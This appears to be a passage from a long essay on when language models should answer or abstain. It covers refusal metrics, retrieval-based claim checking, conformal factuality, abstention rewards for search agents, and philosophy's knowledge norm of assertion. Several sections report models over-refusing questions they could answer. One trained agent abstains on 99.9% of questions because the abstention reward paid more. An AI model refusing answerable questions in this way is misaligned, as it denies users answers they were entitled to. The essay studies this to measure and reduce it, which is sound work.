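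Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong. It abstains on the other 50, of which it would have got 35 wrong. The best fit is ρ = 0.59, which gives a Refusal Index of 0.57. If the model had abstained at random, we would expect 25 errors in each half and an index of 0.

Pan and colleagues varied the prompt to make five models more or less cautious on SimpleQA. The number of abstentions changed a great deal, but the index stayed mostly stable. It varied by 9% relative to its average, compared with 31% for accuracy and 22% for SimpleQA's combined score. So telling a model to be careful changes its threshold for answering but does little to improve its judgment. Across 16 models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index. These results are from 2025 and include none of the current leading models.

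The index also has weaknesses. It relies on forced answers, which may differ from those the model would have given freely, as in Zong and colleagues' test, and it assumes a normal distribution. Its rankings of models from eight test settings agreed only moderately, although Pan and colleagues call them stable. They scored 0.47 for agreement, compared with 0.87 for rankings by accuracy and 0.25 for random rankings. The index did better than accuracy after Pan and colleagues removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rates. The index also sets no limit on the error rate, since a model with a high index may still answer nearly every question and get most of them wrong.

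A model's judgment can depend heavily on the kind of question. For five open models, the index averaged 0.48 on questions that required recalling facts from Wikipedia, and 0.56 when the prompt contained a passage with counterfactual information. Pan and colleagues then mixed the Wikipedia questions with an equal number whose passages either contradicted themselves or lacked the answer. The average fell to 0.24 in the mix with contradictory passages and 0.32 in the mix with passages that lacked the answer, although Mistral Large held steady at 0.52 in the second mix. A developer who had audited abstention only on recall questions would not have anticipated these drops, and a system that looks things up will often be given a passage without the answer.

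## Checking answers against retrieved documents

A document might show whether a particular date for Kalai's birthday is right, which a held-out test cannot do. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. The model can still ignore or misread them, so some systems also check the finished answer against the passages.

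### Claim by claim

Suppose a model writes "Delegates signed the agreement in Geneva in 1954" (an example adapted from *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The system retrieves a passage that describes the signing in Geneva but doesn't include the year. It splits the answer into two claims, one about the place and one about the date, and a checker tests each claim against the passage. The checker can be another language model or a much smaller entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another.

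The claim about Geneva passes, but the claim about 1954 fails even though nothing in the passage contradicts it. The system therefore gives the place, which it would have withheld by abstaining from the whole answer. It can then search again for the date, weaken the claim to "in the 1950s" if some passage supports that, or leave the date out.

Huang and colleagues compared these policies on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts. A supported claim scored 1 point, a supported but weakened one 0.6, an unsupported one −1 and a deleted one 0. The table shows the average score per claim, with counts calculated from the published rates.

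| Policy | Supported claims released | Unsupported claims released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 10,804 | 901 | 0.85 |
| Release or withhold whole answers | 7,236 | 129 | 0.61 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,690 | 133 | 0.90 |
| Weaken doubtful claims, or delete them | 10,935 | 150 | 0.91 |

Most of the benefit came from judging claims separately. Deleting individual claims left about as many unsupported claims as withholding whole answers did, but kept roughly 3,450 more supported ones. Weakening claims saved only 262 of the 882 that deletion removed.

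Making uncertain claims less specific helped more in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026). If a model is unsure that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, the system can fall back on the month or the year. This improved the average of the risk-coverage curve by up to 36% compared with deleting uncertain claims. However, the system used the model's own stated confidence to choose which claims to weaken, and used documents only to grade the results.

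A system can also rewrite an unsupported claim to fit the evidence, but it may change too much. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews a comparison of two such editors, EFEC and RARR, working from the same retrieved passages. On one set of questions, EFEC improved the measure of support by 12.9 points but preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases. RARR improved it by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

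### What the model knows and what the documents contain

Retrieved passages affect what the model writes in the first place. A model that knows the answer should give it even if the passages are useless. Otherwise, it should answer from a relevant passage, or abstain if there is none. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested all four combinations of whether the model knows the answer and whether it has a relevant passage.

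The researchers first sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B without documents to identify the questions it knew, about half of them. They then gave it ten passages with each question. Either one passage was relevant, or all ten were irrelevant but chosen to resemble the question. They also tested two tuned versions of the model, one trained with R-Tuning and the other with in-context fine-tuning, which here used the same kind of targets as R-Tuning but included irrelevant passages in the training prompts. The percentages below are calculated from the published rates.

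| Model's knowledge | Passages | Desired response | Untuned | R-Tuning | In-context fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | One relevant | Right answer | 99% | 90% | 80% |
| Doesn't know | One relevant | Right answer | 74% | 68% | 49% |
| Knows | All irrelevant | Right answer | 14% | 14% | 57% |
| Doesn't know | All irrelevant | Abstention | 37% | 76% | 58% |

Without any passages, the untuned model correctly answered 78% of the questions it knew and never abstained on them. Adding ten irrelevant passages cut its correct answers to 14%. Zhou and colleagues emphasise over-refusal, which rose from zero to 35.5%, but wrong answers were a bigger problem, since the model now gave them to half of the questions it knew. R-Tuning reduced wrong answers to 18% but raised over-refusal to 67.8%, so it did not help the model correctly answer more of the questions it knew. In-context fine-tuning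 lowered over-refusal to 27.0%.

With a single relevant passage, the ranking reversed, as the untuned model stopped abstaining and did better than both tuned versions. In-context fine-tuning had presumably taught the model to ignore passages, since every passage in its training was useless. Adding relevant passages to the training did not solve this. Versions whose training target was always an answer never abstained in any test, and a version trained on both kinds of example abstained on only 6% of questions when all the passages were irrelevant.

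Zhou and colleagues had more success with a rule outside the model. The rule compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages to decide whether to answer from memory, answer from the passages or consider abstaining. With ten irrelevant passages, it reduced the in-context model's over-refusal to 17.6% and raised the share of responses that were either right or proper abstentions from 62% to 73%.

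### Conformal factuality

A developer can't know from checking claims alone how often released answers will still contain an unsupported one. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold for keeping a claim so that a set share of answers, such as 80%, contain no unsupported claims. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim fails this standard.

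The method makes an answer less specific until it is likely enough to be correct. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, but a model is more likely to be right if it says only that he was born in Kentucky. In practice, Mohri and Hashimoto's system splits the answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those that score below a threshold.

To set the threshold, people label the claims in a set of held-out answers as supported or unsupported. For each answer, the developer records the highest score among the unsupported claims, because a threshold just above that score would remove them all. With 30 answers and an 80% target, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold just above the 25th. By the same reasoning as in conformal abstention, the probability that this threshold removes every unsupported claim from a new answer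 is at least 25/31, or about 81%.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, scoring each claim by how many of five further answers repeated it. This score measures consistency, and only the people labelling the claims used documents. On short biographies, the share of answers with no unsupported claims rose from about 25% to 80%, but filtering removed about half the claims. The filtered biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, for example, kept his career but omitted his date and place of birth.

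Later systems score claims against retrieved passages. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna as a search agent, a model that decides whether to search again before it answers. The next table shows the results for a 95% target.

| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported answers, no filter | 81% | 65% | 85% |
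| Claims kept by the filter | 24% | 11% | 43% |
| Answers with any claim left | 36% | 17% | 51% |
| Fully supported, among answers with a claim left | 95% | 89% | 96% |

An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success under this method. On Natural Questions, about 98% of the filtered answers passed, but 83% were empty. Of the answers that weren't empty, 89% were fully supported. That is much better than 65%, but below the 95% that the target might suggest. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) reported a similar loss of content in an earlier test with older models, where between 10% and 51% of answers kept any claims at the same target.

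Part of this loss probably comes from the small calibration sets. Rehman and Yeh used 30 answers in each set, so at 95% the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores. One unsupported claim with an unusually high score can therefore raise the threshold enough to remove every claim from most other answers. With 200 calibration answers, the threshold would be the tenth-highest score.

The scoring method may also be part of the problem. It multiplies each passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim and takes the highest product. But a passage can be similar to a claim without supporting it. For example, "signed in Geneva in 1954" and "signed in Geneva in 1955" are almost equally similar to a passage about the signing, even if the passage gives one of those years.

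Entailment models test support more directly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small entailment models filtered claims as well as much larger language models did, with a fraction of the computation. But when they calibrated the filter on claims from GPT-4 and used it on another model's answers, the share of fully supported answers could fall below the target, most severely in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

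### Training search agents to abstain

A search agent can search again when its first search fails, so which questions it can answer depends partly on how well it searches. Developers usually train such agents by rewarding only correct answers. According to *BAPO* (2026), agents trained this way almost never say "I don't know", even when the evidence is insufficient.

TruthRL gives an abstention the same reward on every question. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, vary it instead. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a changing amount for abstaining. Before this training, they run an agent that always answers and measure its success rate p on each question. The base reward for abstaining is then

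1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1, and p counts as at least 0.05. With γ at 0.2, which gave the best balance in their tests, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question the agent almost never gets right, 0.13 on one it gets right half the time and 0.02 on one it gets right 90% of the time.

An answer earns p on average, so at this setting answering pays more than abstaining once p exceeds about 25%. With γ at 1, the break-even point is 50%. (The paper compares the abstention reward with p^γ instead of p, which would make the agent look far bolder than the rewards justify.)

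A second term discourages excess refusal. The success rates imply an expected share of abstentions, e, for each batch of training questions. If the actual share, a, is higher, the reward for abstaining drops from its base value R to

R − (R + 1)(a − e)/(1 − e).

Suppose the base reward for abstaining is 0.2 and the agent is expected to abstain 20% of the time. If it abstains 60% of the time, the reward falls to −0.4, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. If it always abstains, the reward is −1. A similar adjustment raises the reward when the agent abstains too little.

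The next table gives averages over three question sets in which every question requires several facts. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, which had first learned to search by training on a stronger model's examples.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Training with AWA-RL led to about as many wrong answers as training with the fixed reward, but 4 points more right ones. On average, 66.2% of the answers given after AWA-RL training were right, compared with 55.9% after training with no reward for abstaining.

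The difference was greater for agents that had not learned from examples first. A fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining made such an agent abstain on 99.9% of questions. An untrained agent rarely finds the right answer, so it can earn more by abstaining than by trying to answer. With AWA-RL, the agent abstained on 25% of questions and got 46% right.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues did not test the agent that always answers with a confidence gate added, an important comparison because such gates often matched trained abstention on questions without retrieval. They also removed the questions that the agent failed every time from the training set, reasoning that it would learn nothing from them. That is true when only correct answers earn a reward, but when abstaining also earns one, those are the questions on which the agent most needs to learn to abstain.

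Like R-Tuning's labels, the success rates can become outdated during training. The penalty for excess refusal corrects how often the agent abstains, but not which questions it abstains on.

### Errors in the documents and the checker

A claim can pass the check and still be wrong, because the document it agrees with may be wrong. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. An answer that copies the name is faithful to the passage but out of date. Finding the same name on several pages may not help, because the pages may all be based on one article.

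The check also fails when documents are missing, because it then withholds true claims. This is most likely for subjects that few people have written about. An agent trained with AWA-RL may have a similar bias, since it gets a larger reward for abstaining on topics where it was weak to begin with. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that people who ask about minority cultures, for instance, could get "not enough information" more often than others.

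A check that looks only for support can fail when documents conflict. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, built a gate that combines two measures, how consistent the model's answers are and what share of their words appear in the supplied text. Ten of the test questions came with two sources that contradicted each other, so the right response was to abstain. The gate let GPT-4o answer seven of them, because the model kept choosing the same source and its answer did appear there. When the prompt told the model to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it abstained on all ten. The test was very small and the models are old, but a better measure of support would not remove the problem. One of the two sources does support the answer, so the checker also has to look for contradictions. One of the entailment scores that Chen and colleagues tested rejects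 a claim if any sentence in the reference text contradicts it.

The checker may also share the model's mistakes. In both studies by Rehman and Yeh, the model that wrote the answers, or one from the same family, also split them into claims and labelled each claim as supported or not. A model that misreads a passage when writing may misread it the same way when checking, which would make the published rates of support too high.

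Even a modest overlap between the checker's mistakes and the model's can raise the share of released claims that are unsupported. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, and a checker passes 81 of the 90 supported claims and one of the 10 unsupported ones. About 1% of the released claims are then unsupported. If the checker instead passes five of the unsupported claims because it shares the model's mistakes, the figure is about 6%. The checker's records would differ only by four extra claims marked as supported.

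A developer can find such errors by having people label a sample. Goren and colleagues did this with 500 examples to check the agent that graded their claims against Wikipedia. People agreed with 92% of the agent's "supported" grades, and the agent missed about a tenth of the claims that people had labeled as supported.

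## Whether an answer that passes the check counts as known

Even a system with careful checks will release some false answers. Suppose 95 of the 100 answers it releases are true. The five false ones break the knowledge norm, because nobody can know something false. The other 95 comply only if the system knows them, and being right may not be enough for that, just as someone who guesses a coin toss correctly does not know how the coin landed.

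### The case for the knowledge norm

Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without the authority to give it. Part of the evidence is how people challenge assertions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on knowledge norms. If someone says that the library is shut, a listener can ask "How do you know?", even though the speaker did not mention knowledge. "Do you know that?" is a more direct challenge, and "You don't know that!" rejects the speaker's right to make the claim. These replies, and their increasing aggressiveness, make sense if only knowledge gives a speaker that right.

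G. E. Moore noticed that sentences such as "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sound absurd, although they could easily be true. Defenders of the norm explain that anyone who asserts "Dogs bark" presents themselves as knowing it, and then denies knowing it in the rest of the sentence. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, shows that the same absurdity can arise over several turns of a conversation. A speaker says that it is raining, admits when challenged to not knowing this, and then insists that it is raining.

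Lotteries provide a third kind of evidence. Many people think it wrong to tell someone flatly "Your ticket will lose" before the draw, even when the ticket is almost certain to lose. Williamson explains this by saying that nobody knows it will lose. Benton puts less weight on this evidence because some people, including some who defend the norm, find the assertion acceptable.

In *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, Graham (2023) replies that speakers can present themselves as knowing what they assert even if no rule requires them to know it. Peter van Elswyk, for example, proposes that a plain statement contains a silent "I know". "Whales are mammals, but I don't know that they are" would then sound contradictory because of what the words mean, whatever the rules of assertion are.

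### What it means to grant that a system has beliefs

On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires belief, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that they do but still judges their output by whether the system has evidence for it. For example, "Your package arrives Tuesday" is unjustified if the system has no access to tracking data. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) instead adapts the standard definitions of knowledge so that they could apply to language models.

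If we assume that a system believes every answer it releases, we can set aside the objection that it cannot know anything because it has no beliefs. But the system may still lack reasons for its answers and any idea of how reliable they are. The assumption also leaves open whether the believer is the model alone or the model together with its checks.

### Lotteries and lucky answers

Lotteries suggest that a high chance of being true is not enough to make the system's 95 true answers knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, describe a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets, in which any one ticket has a 99.95% chance of losing. Many philosophers deny that anyone can know before the draw that a particular ticket will lose. If they are right, a 95% chance of being true is not enough for knowledge either.

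A stricter audit would not solve the problem. Finding no errors in about 6,000 released answers would support an upper limit of 0.05% on the error rate, which matches the lottery ticket's chance of winning. Someone who believed an answer only because of that audit would be in the same position as the ticket holder.

But the odds may not be the only reason to trust a model's answer. Someone who reads a football score in a newspaper seems to know it, even if newspapers misprint scores more often than one time in 2,000. The printed score depends on what happened in the match, while a lottery ticket holder's belief that the ticket will lose has no connection to the draw. A model's answer can also depend on the facts, through the text it learned from. The lottery problem therefore applies to people who trust an answer only because of the system's error rate, but it does not show that the system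 itself lacks knowledge.

The safety condition is one attempt to say what knowledge requires beyond high probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the condition as follows: if the person were to believe the claim, it would be true. Roughly, someone who knows a thing could not easily have been wrong about it. This excludes lucky guesses, which nearly everyone agrees are not knowledge, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*. If a model picked a date at random and happened to get Kalai's birthday, the answer would be true but unsafe, because the same process would nearly always have produced a false one.

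Systems with the same audit result can differ greatly in safety. The table shows three hypothetical systems that each get about 95 of 100 answers right.

| How often the system is right | True answers | True answers that could easily have been false |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time on every question | about 95 | all or none, depending on whether 1 in 20 counts as "easily" |
| Always on 90 questions, half the time on 10 | about 95 | about 5 |
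| Always on 95 questions, never on 5 | 95 | none |

An audit could distinguish these systems by asking each question several times, but not by grading one answer to each. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats every time, but false answers are not knowledge anyway. Among true answers, agreement between samples is some evidence of safety, meaning that the model could not easily have been wrong. It is not conclusive, because a model may repeat a correct date that it learned from a careless page that could easily have given the wrong one.

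### Which process has to be reliable

Under reliabilism, whether a true belief is knowledge depends on how well the process that produced it works in general. *Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel, 2012) summarises Alvin Goldman's original theory as the view that a true belief is knowledge when a reliable mechanism produced it. Goldman later left the success rate required for justified belief vague, though it can be less than 100% and must be well above 50%. If 95 of 100 answers that pass the check are true, and 95% is enough for knowledge, the system knows all 95, including any that were lucky.

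This conclusion treats the 100 answers as products of one process. Suppose that all five errors were among ten medical questions, as in the earlier example of a system that met its overall error limit. The process behind a correct medical answer is then 95% reliable if we define it as answering all 100 questions, but only 50% reliable if we define it as answering the medical ones.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that every belief raises this problem. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes there is one near the house. The particular events in Smith's eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and these events belong to countless types. One type is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is recognising a maple by its leaves, which is more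 reliable. A third is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually unreliable, although here the obstruction is a window.

Until reliabilists say which type matters, their theory does not settle whether Smith's belief is justified. They also cannot choose whichever type gives the intuitively correct result in each case. Conee and Feldman compare this to explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, then deciding which horses were suitable after seeing the results.

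This problem arises in practice with confidence gates. Terven and colleagues' selector released wrong answers far more often on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA. Whether a correct answer to an NQ-Open question came from a reliable process depends on whether we describe the process as "answering factual questions" or "answering questions like those in NQ-Open".

James Beebe proposed a general rule for choosing the description. It starts with everything a given information-processing procedure produces and divides this into smaller classes until no further division would change the success rate. In the example, it would separate medical answers from the rest. It might then separate common diseases from rare ones, in which case a correct answer about a common disease could count as knowledge after all.

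Dutant and Olsson object that this rule may fail to pick out a single type, or may make reliability the same as truth. A language model that always gives its most likely answer illustrates the second possibility. Its answer to a given question never changes, so its success rate depends on the exact question. The divisions would continue until each class contained a single question, with a success rate of 100% or 0%. Every true answer would then count as reliable, however the model arrived at it.

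Other reliabilists identify the relevant process by how people ordinarily describe it. Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that they largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters reached them. People might similarly agree that a model "remembered" a date or "looked it up". They are less likely to agree on whether the relevant process is remembering facts or remembering medical facts.

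Goldman argues that people can judge whether a method is reliable without settling on an exact description of it. In his example, Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots and concludes that her technique is reliable, although he cannot describe it in detail. A developer who audits a model can judge its reliability in a similar way. But if Henry has watched only free throws, he has learned little about her long shots, and a developer who audits mostly non-medical questions likewise learns little about the model's medical answers. Even five errors in ten medical answers would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

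### Support for a class and support for one answer

An audit supports all 100 answers equally, including the five false ones. A page that gives Kalai's birthday supports one particular date.

Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition for knowledge requires that the person would not have believed the claim if it had been false. Someone who believes a date only because the system passed an audit does not meet this condition, because the audit result would have been just as favorable if the system had released a wrong date. Someone who relies on a document check can meet it, because an accurate page would still have given the right date and a working checker would have rejected the wrong one.

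The page also has to be a good source. Sanford Goldberg argues that a listener does not gain knowledge from a true report if the speaker's own belief was not quite justified, even if the listener made no mistake. By the same reasoning, a system that copies the right date from a carelessly written page does not know the date. A developer needs an audit to find out how often such pages and checkers are right. The audit can then give a reason to trust the check, while the page connects the particular answer to the facts.

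An audit can provide this reason only if its results could have been bad. Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and so that the gauge was right. After many such readings she infers that the gauge is reliable, although nothing she did could have revealed a fault. A developer who had a model grade its own answers without reference answers would make nearly the same mistake. Independent reference answers avoid it because they can show that the model is wrong.

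### Reliability without reasons

Even if an audit gives the developer good reason to trust the answers, the system may have no such reason. Internalists hold that knowledge requires grounds that are available to the person who has it. Two well-known cases support them:

- **The clairvoyant.** Laurence BonJour imagines Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. One day he simply finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York.
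- **Truetemp.** Keith Lehrer imagines a man whose surgeon has secretly implanted a thermometer in his head that causes accurate thoughts about the temperature. He accepts them without reflection and never checks them. He thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is.

Internalists say that neither man's belief counts as knowledge. BonJour argues that, as far as such a person can tell, the belief is no better than a stray hunch. A language model could be in much the same position, because its training may produce mostly true answers without giving it any grounds to think they are true. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024) similarly concludes that language models can reliably pass on information but lack the reflective justification that Hila considers necessary for knowledge.

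Externalists, who hold that a person can know something without having access to what makes it knowledge, have several replies. Goldman agrees that the two men seem to lack knowledge but thinks this intuition is misleading. People judge a belief by comparing how it arose with familiar good and bad processes, such as sight and wishful thinking. Clairvoyance and brain implants do not resemble the good ones, so people judge them harshly even in stories where they are reliable. People's intuitions about language models could be misleading for the same reason.

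Nagel thinks this does not explain why people respond negatively instead of having no clear reaction, and argues that Truetemp is not reliable. The implant produces a thought, but Truetemp also has to accept it, and he does so without reflection. Someone who accepts puzzling thoughts this way would accept false ones too, so the process as a whole is unreliable even if every thought happens to be correct. On this view, a confidence gate could matter, because a model that answers everything is like Truetemp, whereas a system with a gate rejects some of the model's answers. The gate helps only if it is part of whatever has the belief and rejects the answers it should often enough.

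In *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, Beebe (2004) argues that Lehrer's story leaves out too much. Real people who gain a new sense adjust to it slowly and with difficulty. Beebe finds that readers no longer think Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified once they realise how much more than an implant he would need.

*On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* accepts that Truetemp lacks knowledge but gives a different reason. An archer becomes skilled through instruction and practice, and Truetemp has had neither, so his accuracy is not a skill. This account might treat two of the methods for language models differently, because training with TruthRL involves many graded attempts, which is somewhat like practice, while attaching a correctness probe to an unchanged model gives the model no practice.

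Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal and reflective knowledge, explained in UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, offers a compromise. Animal knowledge requires only an appropriate connection to the truth, while reflective knowledge also requires some perspective on that connection. A system could then have animal knowledge of its safe, true answers without reflective knowledge of any of them. Whether it may assert them depends on which kind of knowledge the norm of assertion requires.

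### Weaker norms

Many philosophers think the knowledge norm is too strict. The truth norm, which Matthew Weiner defends, requires only that an assertion be true. Weiner points out that people make acceptable predictions without knowing they will come true. The five false answers still break this norm, but all 95 true ones satisfy it, including lucky guesses. A developer who removed every error would satisfy the norm without having to show that the system knew anything.

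Jonathan Kvanvig's norm of assertion requires justified belief instead of truth. If a 95% success rate justifies a belief, the system may assert all 100 answers, including the five false ones. But the success rate again depends on how the process is described, because the system's medical answers are right only half the time. An internalist might say that none of the answers is justified, except perhaps those for which the system has found a document.

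Jennifer Lackey's version requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, but not that the speaker believe it. It might therefore suit people who doubt that language models have beliefs. It also permits people to say that a lottery ticket will lose, so Lackey needs another explanation for why saying so sounds wrong.

Graham approaches the question through the rules that people actually enforce. In an experiment by John Turri, Maria consults an inventory of her watches, which lists a 1990 Rolex. The inventory is extremely accurate, but this entry is wrong. More than 80% of participants said that she should not tell a guest that she has the watch. Turri concluded that people require assertions to be true.

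Graham objects that "should" can refer to Maria's goals as well as to what the rules allow. When Reuter and Brössel asked instead whether she was permitted to say it, nearly 77% said yes. Marsili and Wiegmann asked about the assertion after she had made it, and 155 of 200 participants gave answers that allowed her assertion to be false. Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that she broke the rule but had a good excuse. Graham concludes that the best assertions express knowledge but permissible ones require less.

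Maria's inventory resembles a system that has done well in an audit, but these experiments do not show what error rate people would accept. The later versions left out the statement that the inventory was extremely accurate and included only the statement that its mistakes were rare.

Mandelkern and Dorst go further. They think that people should say what they believe, and that a belief can be quite weak. If Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 lottery tickets and 1,500 colleagues have one each, someone asked who will win can reasonably say "It'll be Claire", although there is a 75% chance that this is wrong. Similarly, if 98 people have accepted an invitation and each has a 1% chance of not coming, the host can say that 98 guests will come, although the chance that they all will is only 37%.

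On their account, a speaker has to balance accuracy against informativeness. If the question is who will win, "Someone will win" is certain but useless, while "Claire" is a useful best guess.

Mandelkern and Dorst also dispute the evidence for the knowledge norm. If someone says "I don't know" and then offers a guess at a friend's request, "How do you know?" would be a strange reply. Like Moore's sentences, "John will bring Indian food, but I'm not completely confident that he will" sounds wrong. If that oddness revealed a norm, people could assert only what they were completely certain of, which would rule out most conversation. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, but admit they cannot explain why.

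The table applies these norms to the 100 answers, assuming that the system believes all of them.

| Norm | Five false answers | 95 true answers | Error rate it would tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | forbidden | permitted only if known | none |
| Truth | forbidden | all permitted | none |
| Justified belief | permitted if justified | permitted if justified | well below 50%, if justification means reliability |
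| Graham's social norm | permitted with good reasons | permitted with good reasons | no figure given |
| Weak belief | permitted in a relaxed context | permitted in a relaxed context | 75% or more in some contexts |

The weak belief norm could permit even most of o4-mini's answers on SimpleQA, 76% of which were wrong, if they were its best guesses and everyone understood that. But Mandelkern and Dorst think the required accuracy depends on the context, and that witnesses under oath, for example, have to meet a higher standard. Goldberg defends a similar view, in which the standard depends partly on what the people in a conversation need and how good they can expect the available information to be. On that view, a pharmacy's customers would be entitled to more accurate answers than trivia players.

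A user can also set the standard explicitly. Zong and colleagues asked models for their best guess after an abstention, so a weakly supported answer was acceptable. DeepSeek-V3 was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, so it should not have guessed, even under the weak belief norm.

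## Whether a speaker can follow the norm without knowing that it knows

Suppose some of a system's answers count as knowledge, but the system has no internal way to identify which ones. The KK principle and the knowledge norm together would forbid the system to assert any of them. Williamson defends the norm but rejects the principle, so he can avoid this conclusion.

### The argument against the KK principle

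The principle is plausible if knowledge requires extremely strong evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes an argument like this to Jaakko Hintikka. Suppose that people know something only if no further inquiry could give them a reason to stop believing it. Finding out that they didn't know it would be such a reason, so their evidence must already rule out that discovery. Hintikka accepted that everyday knowledge may be much weaker. A system that relies on a web page or a good audit result doesn't have evidence this strong.

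Williamson's argument is about ordinary knowledge. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is also in a position to know that they are. If the KK principle is true, knowing something is luminous. He begins with feeling cold, which seems to be a good candidate for a luminous condition. Someone feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. The person attends closely to the feeling all morning but notices no change from one millisecond to the next. The argument then has four steps:

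1. If the person knows at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later. Otherwise they could easily have been wrong, and a belief that could easily have been wrong is not knowledge.
2. If feeling cold is luminous, then whenever the person feels cold, they know it.
3. So if the person feels cold at one moment, they also feel cold a millisecond later.
4. The person feels cold at dawn. If noon is six hours away, applying step 3 about 21.6 million times implies that they still feel cold at noon, when in fact they feel hot.

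Step 1 assumes a margin for error around anything a person knows. Williamson keeps this assumption and concludes that feeling cold is not luminous, meaning that a person can feel cold without being in a position to know it.

The same reasoning applies to anything that people gain or lose gradually, including knowledge. A training run could save 1,000 copies of a model, each slightly more likely than the one before to give Kalai's birthday correctly. The first copy guesses, and the last is almost never wrong. If the last copy knows the date, some copy must be the first to know it. The copy just before that one doesn't know the date but is nearly identical, so if either believes that it knows, the other probably believes so too. The belief "I know this" could therefore easily have been false, so the first copy to know the date doesn't know that it knows.

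In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker objects that step 1 requires more than safety does. A belief is unsafe only if the person could easily have held it falsely. If people stopped believing they felt cold at the exact moment they stopped feeling cold, they would never have the false belief, and the argument would fail. Berker thinks Williamson simply assumes there is no such link between feelings and beliefs about them.

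This reply is more convincing for feelings than for knowledge. Brian Weatherson and Earl Conee defend luminosity for feelings in a similar way, but they concede that people often believe they know something when they don't.

Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh reject the safety condition, and doing so might save the KK principle. They imagine someone drinking pure water beside a person who has just won the lottery and would have poisoned the water after losing. The drinker seems to know the water is pure, although the belief could easily have been false. Berker finds such examples unconvincing because it is unclear whether the drinker knows this, or whether the two outcomes are similar enough for safety to matter.

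### Complying without being able to tell

If the KK principle is false, a model can satisfy the knowledge norm without introspection, because the norm requires only that it know what it asserts.

In *Assertion, Knowledge and Action*, Maitra and Weatherson use Williamson's argument against his own norm. Raj has correctly worked out that he and his business partner Nik should buy flood insurance. But the call is so close that he doesn't know it, because with slightly different evidence the conclusion would have been wrong. When Nik asks whether they should buy insurance, the norm forbids Raj to say yes. He has to answer "I don't know" while phoning the agent to buy it. Maitra and Weatherson find this absurd and argue that if Raj is right to buy the insurance on these grounds, he may also say that he and Nik should buy it.

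They suggest two replacements. The first permits people to assert something only if their attitude to it responds properly to their evidence. The second permits it only if they should act as if it were true. A developer who sets a lower confidence threshold for a trivia game than for a pharmacy already does something like the second. But the argument covers only claims about what to do, so it does not show that a model may state a birthday it doesn't know.

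### Accord and guidance

Behaviour can comply with a norm without being guided by it. A driver whose car can't go faster than 50 kilometres an hour never breaks a higher speed limit, but the limit doesn't influence how they drive. Almotahari (2025) makes a similar point about the rules of cooperative conversation in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. Accidental compliance is fragile, so it can't explain a stable pattern of behaviour.

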